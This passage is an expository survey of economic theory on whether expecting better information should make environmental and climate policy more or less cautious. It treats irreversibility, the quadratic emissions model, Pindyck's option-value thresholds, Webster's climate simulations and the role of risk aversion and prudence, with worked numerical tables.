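Here d is the change in the best *b* when *a* rises slightly. The equation holds only if any two beliefs that lead to the same *b* at one level of *a* also do so at every other level. If it holds and *b* is a single number, better information raises the best *a* if M + d_b is positive throughout and lowers it if the sum is negative throughout. In the firm's case, M is 1/a and d is v′/(a·v″).

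If the equation fails, the direction depends on the priors and signals, even when society's beliefs can change only slightly. Salanié and Treich show that it fails for most welfare functions. It always holds when *w* is linear in *x*, because beliefs then affect *b* only through the expected value of *x*. With risk aversion, few utility functions satisfy it, which is why Gollier and colleagues' best-known result is about one family of utility functions. A modeller who chooses a formula for damages or profits because it is convenient may therefore also be determining the direction of the effect.

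De Lara takes a geometric approach, listing what society can get in each state after each first choice. In the product example, someone who abstains gets 0 whether the product is safe or dangerous, written (0, 0). A user can get (0, −20) without treatment or (−8, −8) with it. In the land example, an acre already developed yields (4, −5), and a wild acre can yield (4, −5) or (0, 0).

Suppose that one list consists of every sum of an item from the other list and an item from some third list. The choice with the longer list is then the other choice plus a separate decision, and any news that bears on this decision has extra value. A wild acre is a developed acre plus the decision whether to add (−4, 5), which cancels the development, so learning favours leaving the land wild. Using the product is abstaining plus a decision about treatment, so learning favours use. The difference between the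 two values of J is the best expected value of the extra decision alone, which is convex in *p* for the same reason J is. If people who abstain can start using the product later, neither list is the other plus an extra decision, and the direction depends on the signal. De Lara concludes that only a restricted class of preferences gives the same direction for all signals.

### How widely does the irreversibility effect hold?

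Narain and colleagues argue that the irreversibility effect is less fragile than these results suggest. Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still show the effect. Salanié and Treich state the theorem with "if and only if". The two statements are compatible because J_a has to be concave only if the effect is to hold for every prior and every signal. In a particular problem, learning can lower *a* even though J_a is not concave, as it did in the clearing test. Narain and colleagues' point can therefore reassure an economist who knows roughly what research is coming, but not one who wants a general principle of precaution.

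Their larger argument rests on a new definition of flexibility. They call the first choice that leaves the most flexibility â, and say the effect holds if the better-informed society chooses an *a* at least as close to â as the other society does. When *a* is a floor or ceiling on *b*, their definition agrees with the usual one. It also applies when the first choice affects later welfare without ruling out any later choice.

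Their main case is the firm mentioned earlier, from Epstein's paper, which fixes its capital before the news about its output price and hires labour afterwards. In this case, σ measures how easily labour can substitute for capital, and μ measures returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2 to the power μ, with μ below 1. Better information lowers the best amount of capital if σ is above 1/(1 − μ) and raises it if σ is below. With μ at 0.8, the threshold is 5. Epstein counted this as an ambiguous response. Narain and colleagues show that the range of output the firm can produce by varying its labour is widest with the least capital when σ is above the same threshold, and with the most capital when σ is below it. Learning therefore always moves the firm's choice of capital towards the wider range of output.

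This result is more than a relabelling, because nothing in their definition guarantees that the thresholds coincide. But it depends on the production function. Suppose that output is 4b − b²/2 + a√b plus a concave term in *a* alone, where *a* is capital and *b* is labour, which stays below 4. More capital then widens the range of output. Let the wage be 1, the capital stock 1, and the price equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Leaving aside the concave term, which news does not affect, one more unit of capital is worth 1.810 without news and 1.804 with perfect news. Learning therefore slightly lowers the best amount of capital, which narrows the range of output.

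Narain and colleagues concede that the effect fails in Epstein's model of saving. A person divides wealth among consumption in three periods. Savings earn a known return at first and an uncertain one later, and news about the uncertain return arrives in between. Money spent in the first period cannot be recovered, so saving is the flexible choice. Expecting news gives the person a reason to save more, to take advantage of a good return. But it also means the person expects to be better off with any given amount of savings, which is a reason to spend more now.

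Which reason is stronger depends on γ, relative risk aversion, which measures dislike of proportional risks to consumption. Better information raises first-period saving if γ is below 1, lowers it if γ is above 1 and has no effect at exactly 1. The changes can be small. In one example, the known return just preserves savings, the uncertain one doubles or halves them with equal odds, and the person does not discount the future. Perfect information then raises saving from 68.0% of wealth to 68.6% if γ is 0.5, and lowers it from 67.9% to 67.6% if γ is 2.

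In this model γ also determines the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/γ, which measures how willing the person is to shift consumption over time. Narain and colleagues therefore ran simulations with preferences that let risk aversion and this elasticity vary separately, comparing perfect information with none. When the elasticity was above 1, learning never reduced saving, whatever the person's risk aversion. When it was below 1, learning could reduce saving even if risk aversion was low. They conclude that learning reduces saving because people are unwilling to shift consumption over time, not because they dislike risk. A person who wants steady consumption benefits little from the chance to save heavily when the return is good, and responds to better prospects by spending some of the gain early.

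They regard this failure as a special case, because the usual way to value an investment is to add up its discounted benefits, which treats benefits in different periods as perfect substitutes. That is reasonable for a single project whose benefits are small compared with total income, but much less so for climate policy or any risk large enough to change how well off people are. Economists who study such risks routinely assume a γ above 1. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), the published version of the paper, still reports that the effect fails when the elasticity is low.

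*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, an intermediate version, adds that the effect holds if the value of information increases with the degree of flexibility. This is close to Jones and Ostroy's approach, and the result depends heavily on how flexibility is defined. If the flexible choice is defined as the one that makes information worth more, the effect follows almost automatically, but nobody can identify that choice without first working out how the value of information varies with *a*. If flexibility instead means leaving more land wild, saving more or being able to vary output more widely, people can recognise the flexible choice in advance, but the prospect of learning will sometimes favour the less flexible one.

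## How can learning justify higher emissions when pollution cannot be undone?

Greenhouse gases are stock pollutants, so their damage depends on how much has built up in the air, including gas emitted decades earlier. Carbon dioxide stays there for a century or so, and countries cannot easily remove what they have already emitted. Global warming therefore looked like a clear case of the irreversibility effect, and several economists argued that the prospect of better information called for larger cuts in emissions now.

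Ulph and Ulph (1997) challenged this argument in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not determine whether expecting to learn more should raise or lower emissions today. A small version of such a model shows why.

### A pollutant that never decays

Suppose that society emits *a* now and *b* later. In each period the benefit of emissions rises up to one unit and falls after that. The pollutant never decays, and the damage grows with the square of the total:

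welfare = a − a²/2 + b − b²/2 − x(a + b)²/2, with b ≥ 0

The unknown state *x* is the severity of the damage. If *x* were known to be 0, society would emit 1 in each period. The limit b ≥ 0 makes pollution irreversible, since society can stop emitting but cannot remove what it has already emitted.

Let m be the severity that society expects when it chooses *b*. One more unit of *b* brings a benefit of 1 − b and adds m(a + b) to expected damage. Society should emit until the two are equal, which gives

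b = (1 − ma)/(1 + m)

If m is above 1/a, this formula gives a negative number, so the best society can do is to emit nothing.

One more unit of *a* also adds m(a + b) to expected damage. It leads society to adjust *b* slightly, but this has no further effect on welfare, because *b* is either already at its best level or stuck at zero. Putting in the best *b* gives the derivative that Epstein's theorem is about:

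- J_a = −(1 + a)m/(1 + m) as long as m is at most 1/a
- J_a = −ma once m is above 1/a

With *a* at 0.5, for example, the numbers are:

| Expected severity m | Best later emissions b | Later harm from one more unit now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 |

Up to a severity of 2, the harm from a unit emitted now rises at a slowing rate. Higher severity makes each unit of the total more damaging, but society responds by emitting less later, so the unit adds to a smaller total. J_a is convex over this range, which favours higher emissions when society expects to learn. At a severity of 2, later emissions reach zero and society cannot cut them further. Beyond that point the harm grows in proportion to the severity, so J_a bends downward, which favours lower emissions. Overall, J_a is neither convex nor concave.

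### When society can cut enough later

Suppose *x* is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If society will learn nothing, it should emit 0.5 in each period. If it will learn *x* before the second period, it should emit 0.6 now, followed by 1 if the pollutant is harmless and 0.2 if it is harmful.

Suppose *a* is 0.5, where one more unit brings a gain of 0.5. If society will learn nothing, total emissions will be 1, and the extra unit will do harm of 1 if *x* is 1 and no harm if *x* is 0. The average harm is 0.5, which equals the gain. If society will learn *x*, it will cut *b* to 0.25 when *x* is 1. Total emissions will then be only 0.75, so the extra unit will do harm of 0.75 in that case and 0.375 on average. That is less than the gain, so society should emit more now. It will also emit much more later if it learns that *x* is 0, but that does not make today's unit any worse, because the pollutant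 is then harmless.

The informed society has higher current emissions but lower expected damage. In the harmful state, the uninformed society emits 1 in total and the informed one emits 0.8, so expected damage falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

The value of information shows the same thing. Perfect information is worth (1 + a)²/24 to a society that has emitted *a*, or 0.042 if it has emitted nothing and 0.094 if it has emitted 0.5. The value rises with past emissions because the decision whether to stop matters more when a society has already polluted more.

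The pollutant's permanence strengthens the effect of learning. Society can tolerate more emissions now because it can make up for them by emitting less later, and this works well only if emissions from both periods add to the same lasting total. If half of the first period's emissions decayed before they could do damage, learning would raise *a* from 0.769 to 0.824, a little over half the increase in the permanent case. If all of them decayed, learning would leave *a* unchanged, because today's emissions would not affect how harmful tomorrow's are.

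Even if society cannot undo the emission of a ton of gas, it may still be able to control the total. The irreversibility starts to matter for learning when society would want a smaller total than it already has.

### When society would want to take emissions back

Now suppose that the severity *x* is 2 with 98% probability and 52 with 2% probability. The expected severity is 3, and a society that will learn nothing should emit 0.143 in each period. A society that will learn *x* should raise *a* to 0.195 if it can remove some of the pollutant later (that is, if *b* can be negative), but lower *a* to 0.129 if it cannot.

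The table shows how much harm one more unit does if *a* is 0.143, where the gain from that unit is 0.857.

| | No learning | Learning, removal possible | Learning, no removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later emissions if x is 2 | 0.143 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Harm from one more unit if x is 2 | 0.571 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Later emissions if x is 52 | 0.143 | −0.121 | 0 |
| Harm from one more unit if x is 52 | 14.86 | 1.12 | 7.43 |
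| Average harm from one more unit | 0.857 | 0.769 | 0.895 |
| Best emissions now | 0.143 | 0.195 | 0.129 |

Learning changes the harm from a unit emitted now in two ways. After good news, society emits more later, so the unit adds to a larger total and does more harm. This did not happen in the previous example, where the good state was harmless, but here even the good state involves some damage. After bad news, society emits less later, so the unit does less harm. If society can remove the pollutant, it takes back most of what it has emitted, and the harm in the bad state falls from 14.86 to 1.12. This easily outweighs the added harm in the good state. Without removal, society can only stop emitting, which halves the harm in the bad state to 7.43. This reduction is too small to offset the added harm in the good state, so each unit emitted now does more harm on average than it would without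 learning.

The limit on removing emissions reverses the effect of learning only when it binds quite firmly. If the worse severity were 7 instead of 52, society would still want to take back some emissions after bad news, but learning would raise *a* slightly even without removal, from 0.192 to 0.193. With the probabilities unchanged, learning lowers *a* only when the worse severity is above about 8.5.

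Because the direction varies, Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. In the quadratic model and others like it, the effect is certain if a society that will learn nothing would already plan to emit nothing in the second period. News could lead such a society to emit more later, but not less. A unit emitted now therefore does at least as much harm on average with learning as without it, so learning cannot raise *a*. Neither example meets this condition, because the uninformed society spreads its emissions evenly over the two periods. A society that expected to have little use for emissions later could meet it.

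The limit binds for greenhouse gases only if society would at some point want to emit a negative amount, which Gollier and colleagues thought rather unlikely. If they are right, the example in which society can cut enough later is the better guide, and the gas's persistence gives no reason for extra caution when better information is on the way. Technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air would have a similar effect if it were cheap enough to use on a large scale. In the example with the rare severe state, removal raises the best *a* under learning from 0.129 to 0.195.

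Adaptation is another way to respond to bad news. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2007), in *Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning*, found that including adaptation weakens the irreversibility constraint. A country that can build sea walls after learning that damage will be severe has less reason to want to undo its past emissions. This depends on adaptation still working at the severities that matter most, just as "learn then act" depends on a remedy that still works when applied late.

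In the working-paper version of their article, Ulph and Ulph also added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an empirical model of global warming that the economist David Maddison had published in 1994. For most parameter values, the best policy was to cut emissions less now if better information about the damage might arrive than if it could not. We would expect this from the quadratic model if the limit seldom binds, and according to Webster, the limit did not bind in their calculations.

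Times Higher Education reported in 1997 that, according to the research, cutting carbon dioxide emissions would be economically damaging and increasing them might be beneficial. Neither claim follows from comparing a society that will learn with one that won't. In the example where learning raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.6, the society that will learn still emits 40% less now than it would if the pollutant were known to be harmless.

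### When cuts in emissions are hard to undo

The quadratic model so far lets society change its emissions freely from one period to the next, as long as they don't fall below zero. In practice, cutting emissions often requires equipment that lasts for decades, so Kolstad weighed the risk of wasted investment against the risk of lasting damage.

The quadratic model can include a sunk cost by requiring that *b* not exceed *a*. A society that cuts emissions now must then make cuts at least as deep in the second period, whatever it learns. This is a harsh version of a sunk cost, but it makes the effect easy to see.

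| What society can do after learning | Best a if x is 0 or 1 | Best a if x is 2 or 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise emissions freely, and remove the pollutant | 0.60 | 0.195 |
| Raise emissions freely, but not remove the pollutant | 0.60 | 0.129 |
| Remove the pollutant, but not raise emissions | 0.71 | 0.199 |
| Neither raise emissions nor remove the pollutant | 0.71 | 0.182 |
| *Best a with no learning, in all four cases* | 0.50 | 0.143 |

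When *x* is 0 or 1, a society that learns the pollutant is harmless would like to emit 1 but can emit no more than it did before. Cutting emissions now therefore reduces the benefits of emitting in both periods, and learning raises *a* more than it did without the rule. In the last column, where society can neither raise emissions nor remove the pollutant, learning raises *a* to 0.182, although the inability to remove the pollutant would on its own have lowered *a* to 0.129.

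A much weaker rule would cancel that reduction. With *a* at 0.143, a society that gets good news wants to raise its emissions to 0.238. If its equipment limited it to 0.230, learning would not change the best *a*. Good news has a probability of 98%, so a small loss in that case matters as much as a large loss after bad news, which has a probability of 2%.

But polluting investments can also be hard to undo. A new coal plant commits its owners to future emissions, much as a scrubber commits them to future control. Gollier and colleagues quote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which described two risks in 1995. Rapid cuts now might force society to retire equipment early, which could later prove unnecessary. Delay might require even faster cuts later, forcing society to retire early whatever it had built in the meantime.

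In the quadratic model, that commitment means that *b* may not fall below *a*. Under this rule, if *x* is 0 or 1, learning lowers *a* from 0.50 to 0.43. A society that learns the pollutant is harmful regrets each unit both because it is still in the air and because the plant that produced it is still running. With the opposite rule, that emissions may not rise, learning raised *a* to 0.71. The pollutant is equally permanent in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which equipment is harder to replace.

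*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) summarises the results of a three-period model that Kolstad published in 1992, in which the stock of pollution is permanent and society learns about the benefits of reducing it. Faster learning lowers first-period emissions if society can reverse its spending on pollution control, but could raise or lower them if that spending is at least partly sunk. The result for reversible spending depends on the model, since learning raised emissions of a permanent pollutant in the quadratic example, which had no sunk costs.

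### Which irreversibility weighs more?

Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, addressed this question with a two-period model of investment in abatement, solved analytically and numerically. Between the two investments, society may learn how severe the damage from greenhouse gases will be. They found that sunk capital lowers the best initial investment and a lasting stock of gas raises it, but the effect of sunk capital is much stronger. It is also stronger than the effect of making the risk of damage depend on the stock of gas, which always raised the best investment.

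Fisher and Narain kept the prospect of learning fixed and varied how irreversible the capital and the gas were. They did not compare a society that will learn with one that will not. In the quadratic model the two comparisons give the same result, because a society that will learn nothing plans equal emissions in both periods, and the limits on *b* do not affect that plan. In a model with growing emissions or an existing stock of capital, a limit could bind even without news, so part of the effect they measured may have nothing to do with learning.

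Pindyck took a different approach, in which new information keeps arriving. His example uses the same $2 billion policy, pollutant and discount rate as his later article. The damage again starts at $20 per ton a year, but instead of changing once after ten years, it moves up or down at random, typically by about 20% a year, with no upward or downward trend. Society can observe the damage and adopt the policy at any time, but it cannot recover the $2 billion.

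Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, society should adopt the policy once the damage reaches $16 per ton, but Pindyck found that it should wait until $32. At the current damage of $20 per ton, adopting the policy now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion, while the option to adopt it at the best time is worth $0.78 billion.

In this model, the threshold doubles because society expects to observe how the damage changes. A society that faced the same random changes but could never observe them would expect the damage to stay at its current level, so it would have no reason to wait and would use the $16 threshold. The threshold also rises with the size of the changes. If the damage typically moved by 40% a year, society should wait until it reached about $60, and at 60% a year, about $101.

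The decay rate has a surprisingly limited role. If the pollutant never decayed, Pindyck's formula would put the ordinary threshold at about $10.70 and the threshold with learning at about $21.30. A more lasting pollutant therefore justifies earlier action, but the prospect of learning still doubles the threshold. This is because each ton does the same damage however many others are present, so past emissions don't change the benefit of a further cut. Only the sunk cost of the policy then gives society a reason to wait for more information.

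Pindyck also let society choose how much to cut emissions, because an all-or-nothing policy exaggerates the case for waiting. In this version, doubling the cut more than doubles its cost. When the damage typically changes by 4.5% a year, society should act at $17 instead of $12, and then cut emissions from 300,000 tons to about 111,000. He then let society tighten the policy gradually while the damage grew by an average of 1% a year. Without uncertainty, society should start by cutting emissions to about 70,000 tons. The more uncertain the damage, the smaller this first cut should be. Tightening the policy gradually does not remove the reason to wait, because society cannot recover the cost of each step.

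All of these results assume that damage is proportional to the stock. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* confirmed Pindyck's solution for this case with a complete proof, but showed that his solution for damage that rises with the square of the stock, as in the quadratic example, is wrong. His model therefore lacks a reliable answer for the case where a lasting stock would most strongly connect present and future choices.

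The economists Saphores and Carr reached a different conclusion about large uncertainties when they studied investment to reduce a stock pollutant in a model where the environment itself is uncertain. When the uncertainty was small, they found no simple irreversibility effect, because the lasting pollution and the sunk investment had opposing effects. When it was large enough, they found that society should curb emissions immediately, whereas in Pindyck's example larger uncertainty always led to a longer wait. The results differ partly because the uncertainty in Pindyck's example is about the damage per ton. It is also hard to attribute the difference to learning, because greater uncertainty in this kind of model both increases the risk and makes future news more informative.

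### How large is the effect in climate models?

Theory doesn't settle whether expecting to learn more justifies more or less abatement now, so economists turned to numerical models of the climate and the economy. Learning led to more abatement now in Nordhaus's 1994 calculations and to less in those of Ulph and Ulph. But Webster reviewed these studies and Kolstad's, and points out that the effect was close to zero in all of them.

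One explanation the studies gave was that the damage was never severe enough to make society want negative emissions. The other was that the existing stock of gas was so large and decayed so slowly that a few years' emissions hardly changed it. Webster thought the studies had missed a more basic reason, and tested it with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology model that covers twelve world regions and ten production sectors and includes a simplified atmosphere and ocean. The model was too slow to run thousands of times, so he replaced it with simpler equations that reproduced its results to within about 1%.

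The decision-maker in Webster's study represents the industrialised countries. It first chooses how fast their emissions may grow from 2010 to 2019, between 0% and 1.4% a year, where 1.4% means no controls. It then chooses a rate for 2020 to 2100, between −0.8% and 1.2%. Three things are uncertain: how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, how quickly the oceans absorb heat and carbon, and how costly warming is. Each has a 20% chance of being unfavourable. For example, warming from a doubling is 2.5°C in the favourable case and 4.5°C in the unfavourable one. Webster compared a decision-maker who learns all three values before the second choice with one who learns none of them.

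The news greatly changed the second choice. The informed decision-maker would allow higher emissions than the uninformed one with 80% probability, lower emissions with 14% probability, and the same emissions otherwise. But the news did not change the first choice, which was to impose no controls in either case.

A weakness of this result is that "no controls" was the highest level of emissions the decision-maker could choose, so the model could not have shown learning raising emissions. Webster's sensitivity tests partly address this concern. He varied the probabilities, tried discount rates from 0% to 10%, assumed that the oceans absorb very slowly, and extended the first period to forty years. The two decision-makers still almost always made the same first choice.

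He found a difference only when he assumed a far worse outlook than experts did. With high warming and slow ocean absorption each 85% likely, learning justified stricter controls only when the probability of high damage costs was between 95% and 97.5%.

Webster traced the small effect to the weak link between the two periods. When he fitted a quadratic cost function to the model's results and gave high damage a probability of 50%, the best first-period choice with learning differed from the best choice without it by only about 0.1%. First-period emissions changed the total cost in the second period but barely changed the cost of emitting another unit then, because damage from warming was close to proportional to the concentration of carbon dioxide over the range that near-term policy could affect.

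Learning also has little effect in the quadratic example when the damage is mild. If *x* is 0 or 0.1 instead of 0 or 1, learning raises *a* only from 0.909 to 0.913. Ten times less damage reduces the effect from 0.10 to about 0.004, because the damage is now too small for learning about it to change *b* much, or for a change in *b* to affect *a* much. Webster's explanation is therefore compatible with the earlier ones. If society never wants to take emissions back, the limit on *b* has no effect, and if the damage is nearly proportional to the total, little else connects the two periods.

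Webster next added a stronger connection, in which controls in the first period encourage inventors to develop cleaner technology and so make later cuts less likely to be expensive. When this link was strong, learning changed the first choice over a wide range of beliefs. If the probability of high damage was moderate, learning made the best first-period controls stricter, because the technology was worth developing if society could find out in time whether to use it. Learning made the best controls looser if that probability was high, and made no difference if it was low. He presents this as a crude illustration, since economists disagree about how much climate policy speeds up innovation.

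He explains that the effect of expecting to learn depends on which regret society fears most. It favours higher emissions now if society most fears finding out that it has spent too much on abatement, and lower emissions if the greater fear is having spent too little. He concludes that when society expects to learn, a small chance of very high damage favours lower emissions, and a small chance of very low damage favours higher ones.

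This rule of thumb fits his results on technology, but it is not general. In the quadratic example with severities of 2 and 52, damage has a 2% chance of being very high, yet learning raises emissions if society can remove the pollutant later. The effect there depends on how well society can respond to bad news. A rare disaster favours caution under learning only if society cannot later make up for its earlier emissions.

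Later studies have added other responses, such as adaptation, but they do not always isolate the effect of learning. *The optimal paths of climate change mitigation and adaptation* takes a version of Nordhaus's DICE model that includes adaptation and makes the climate's sensitivity uncertain until the second of two periods. Early cuts in emissions are smaller in this case than when the sensitivity is known from the start. The result could be different if the comparison were with a society that never learns the sensitivity.

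Webster was careful not to conclude that learning is irrelevant to climate policy. The models left out the processes most likely to connect present and future choices, such as a collapse of the ocean circulation that warms Europe, thresholds in ecosystems, and the effect of policy on innovation. Modellers omitted these processes because they were poorly understood, so the near-zero results reflect both how the climate behaves and which processes were easy to model.

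*Learning and climate change*, an overview of later research, notes that the view that action should wait until people know more nevertheless remained influential. Webster argued that most people who hold this view are really disagreeing about climate damage and the cost of cuts. Those who want to wait tend to believe that the damage will be small and the cuts expensive, while those who want to act now believe the reverse. Neither side would change its preferred policy if it expected to learn nothing.

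## How does attitude to risk decide the direction?

The pollution examples subtract damage directly from welfare, so a given amount of damage matters equally to a rich society and a poor one. In the toxic product model, Gollier and colleagues subtract damage from consumption instead, so it matters more when society has less to consume. They find that the prospect of learning can raise or lower exposure in this model, depending on the shape of society's utility function, even if nothing is irreversible.

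### Early consumption as a debt

Total exposure in the second period is C = δa + b, where δ is the share of *a* that is still toxic, and each unit of it does damage *x*. Let z = 1 − x be what a unit consumed in the second period brings after its own damage. Second-period consumption, net of all damage, is then

b − x(δa + b) = zC − δa

Written this way, the second period looks like an investment problem. C is a bet that pays *z* per unit, and society chooses its size after the news. The other term, δa, is a debt that society has to pay whatever happens. If society consumes one more unit now, it can keep its exposure the same by consuming δ less later, so the extra unit costs it δ units of later consumption. In terms of welfare,

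J_a = −δ · E[ v′(zC − δa) ]

where v′ is marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption. Learning therefore lowers *a* if it raises the average marginal utility of later consumption, and raises *a* if it reduces it.

### Richer on average, but more exposed

Two opposing forces affect this average. Gollier and colleagues' example, with δ at 0.9 and *x* at 0.8 or 1.15, shows both. In the example, utility depends on 100 plus net consumption of the product, as though society also had 100 units of something safe in each period. With logarithmic utility, society should consume 5.56 in the first period, which leaves a debt of 5. Suppose a weak test will then move the probability that the product is mild from 50% to either 55% or 45%.

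| | Later consumption b | What society ends up with if the product is mild | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 74.2 | 110.8 | 83.1 |
| Test with a good result | 129.6 | 121.9 | 74.8 |
| Test with a bad result | 18.8 | 99.8 | 91.4 |

With the test, society ends up with 97.9 on average instead of 97.0, because it takes more of the risk when the risk is worth taking. A richer society values an extra unit less, so it has less reason to hold back now. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect.

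But the possible outcomes now range from 74.8 to 121.9, compared with 83.1 to 110.8 before. Learning makes later exposure more variable because society will take a lot of risk after a good result and little after a bad one. People who save against risk respond to this wider spread by consuming less beforehand. This precautionary effect does not depend on irreversibility.

With logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel exactly. Average marginal utility is 1/95 after a good result, after a bad result and with no test, so *a* stays at 5.56. With other utility functions, one effect outweighs the other.

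### Utility functions that give a definite answer

Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much a person dislikes a small gamble of fixed size. Its inverse, 1/A, is risk tolerance. Gollier and colleagues' first proposition concerns utility functions whose risk tolerance changes in a straight line with consumption:

v(c) = γ/(1−γ) · (η + c/γ)^(1−γ)

Most utility functions that economists use belong to this family. If η is 0, γ is relative risk aversion. A γ of 1 gives logarithmic utility, a γ of −1 gives quadratic utility, and utility becomes exponential as γ grows without limit. The proposition is that better information lowers the best *a* if γ is between 0 and 1, raises it if γ is above 1 or negative, and has no effect if γ is 1.

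The proof relies on a scaling property. Let T = η − δa/γ, which is society's risk tolerance when it has the debt and no bet. Whatever society believes, its best exposure is T times a number that depends only on those beliefs, since a society with twice the tolerance faces the same problem on twice the scale. J is therefore γ/(1−γ) · T^(1−γ) times a function of beliefs alone. Differentiating with respect to *a* gives

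J_a = −(1−γ)/γ · (δ/T) · J

J is always convex in beliefs. If γ is between 0 and 1, J_a is a negative multiple of J, so it is concave and, by Epstein's theorem, learning lowers *a*. If γ is above 1 or negative, J_a is a positive multiple of J, so it is convex and learning raises *a*. With logarithmic utility, J is the sum of a term that depends only on *a* and a term that depends only on beliefs, so J_a does not vary with beliefs and learning does not change *a*.

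De Lara traces the scaling property to marginal utility, v′. In this family of utility functions, stretching and shifting consumption only multiplies v′ by a constant, so changing *a* leaves the later decision essentially the same.

According to the second proposition, for any utility function outside the family, better information lowers *a* for some combinations of risk and signal and raises it for others.

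The proof uses a signal that reveals which of two lotteries society faces. If the best exposure is the same for both, the news is useless and *a* does not change. The proof then stretches one lottery slightly and shrinks the other, keeping the best uninformed exposure the same. If learning could never raise *a*, its effect on average marginal utility would have to be at a peak or a trough where the news is useless, so a small stretch in either direction would have no first-order effect. Only linear risk tolerance removes the first-order effect for every pair of lotteries.

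### Prudence and the test P ≥ 2A

The second proposition does not settle what happens if the kind of risk is restricted. That depends on absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which the economist Miles Kimball introduced in 1990 to measure how strongly people save against later risk.

The third proposition covers small risks, where *z* varies little and its average is smaller still. Society's best exposure is then about E[z]/(A · E[z²]). Putting this into the expression for average marginal utility gives approximately

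E[v′] = v′ · ( 1 − S + S · P/(2A) ), with S = (E[z])²/E[z²]

where v′, A and P on the right are taken at −δa. S measures how attractive the bet is. The term −S is the wealth effect, since a better bet makes society richer, and S · P/(2A) is the precautionary effect, since society takes more of a better bet. S is convex in beliefs, so better information raises its average. If P is above 2A, this raises average marginal utility and lowers *a*. If P is below 2A, it raises *a*.

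The fourth proposition gives the same test for a risk of any size with two possible outcomes, such as a product that is either mild or dangerous. Better information always lowers *a* if and only if P ≥ 2A at every level of consumption. For the power functions, A is γ/c and P is (γ+1)/c, so the condition again holds when γ is at most 1, and only then.

A utility function can therefore pass the test without giving a definite answer. If its risk tolerance is not linear, better information lowers *a* for all two-outcome risks but, by the second proposition, raises *a* for some risk with more outcomes. A regulator who treats a chemical as either safe or harmful could get a definite answer, then lose it after allowing for a third level of harm.

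The test, P ≥ 2A, is also demanding. Economists commonly assume that richer people are more willing to accept a given gamble, which requires only P ≥ A. Gollier and colleagues defend the stronger condition by noting that Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans had proposed −v″/(v′)² as a measure of risk aversion. This measure falls with wealth exactly when P ≥ 2A. That makes the condition look natural, but it does not show that people's preferences satisfy it.

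### Adding the irreversibility constraint

So far *b* could be negative, meaning that society could remove some of what it had already consumed. The fifth proposition requires b ≥ 0. The conditions for the reversible case are still enough for better information to lower *a*. These are that P ≥ 2A everywhere and that risk tolerance is linear, the risk is small, or the risk has two outcomes.

After bad enough news, society would like to take back some of its past consumption but cannot. Gollier and colleagues prove that if P ≥ 2A, a unit consumed earlier then harms society more than it would if removal were possible. Irreversibility therefore adds to the precautionary effect. If P is below 2A, irreversibility can work against the effect of learning, and the direction of the overall effect depends on the numbers.

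The most informative test in their simulation moves the probability of the mild state from 50% to 70% or 30%. With γ at 0.5, they report that this test cuts first-period consumption, *a*, from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. Solving the example again shows that the figure of 4 applies if society can clean up everything left over from the first period but no more. If total exposure could fall below zero, so that society gained from the damage, *a* would be 2.3.

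| γ | Best a without a test | With the test, exposure can fall below zero | With the test, exposure can fall to zero | With the test, no removal (b ≥ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

With logarithmic utility, learning matters only through the constraint, so the fall from 5.6 to 4.3 is entirely an irreversibility effect. Gollier and colleagues suggest, but did not check, that this might explain why Nordhaus and others found that learning hardly changed the best climate policy, since many of their models used logarithmic utility and had no irreversibility constraint. Webster's explanation was that the two periods were only weakly connected, but here they are strongly connected and learning still has no effect without the constraint.

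With γ at 2 and no removal, *a* rises, falls and then rises again as the test improves. It rises from 2.91 with no test to 3.03 with a test that gives probabilities of 57% and 43%. At about that point the constraint begins to bind after a bad result. A slightly better test, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, lowers *a* to 3.00, and the 70/30 test raises it to 3.12. Knowing only that research is about to improve is therefore not enough to tell which way *a* should move.

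The table also shows that a society can be more cautious in general and still become less cautious when it expects to learn. Without a test, the society with a γ of 2 is by far the more careful, consuming less than a third as much as the one with a γ of 0.5, but only the society with a γ of 2 becomes less careful when it expects to learn.

### Is γ below 1?

When Gollier and colleagues wrote, econometric estimates of γ ranged from 0.1 to 100. They noted that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds, known as the equity premium puzzle. With any value above 1, learning would favour more exposure unless the constraint outweighed this effect.

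More recent evidence has narrowed the range. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. They found that researchers tend to publish the larger estimates, and that economists assume even larger values in their models. After correcting for publication bias, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The economics figure is exactly at the threshold, where learning has no effect without the constraint, and the finance figures are well above it. Without any irreversibility, learning justifies precaution in the model only if γ is below 1, and neither result supports the claim that it typically is.

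These estimates may not measure γ, however. Elminejad and colleagues used only studies that separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time, whereas γ represents both in Gollier and colleagues' model and in Epstein's model of saving.

The two can be separated in the toxic product example. Suppose society values the second period at its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it would accept in place of the gamble. With constant relative risk aversion and no binding constraint, this amount is κ(100 − 0.9a), and better information raises κ. Learning acts like a higher rate of return on whatever society carries into the second period. As in Epstein's model, a higher return is a reason both to save more and to save less.

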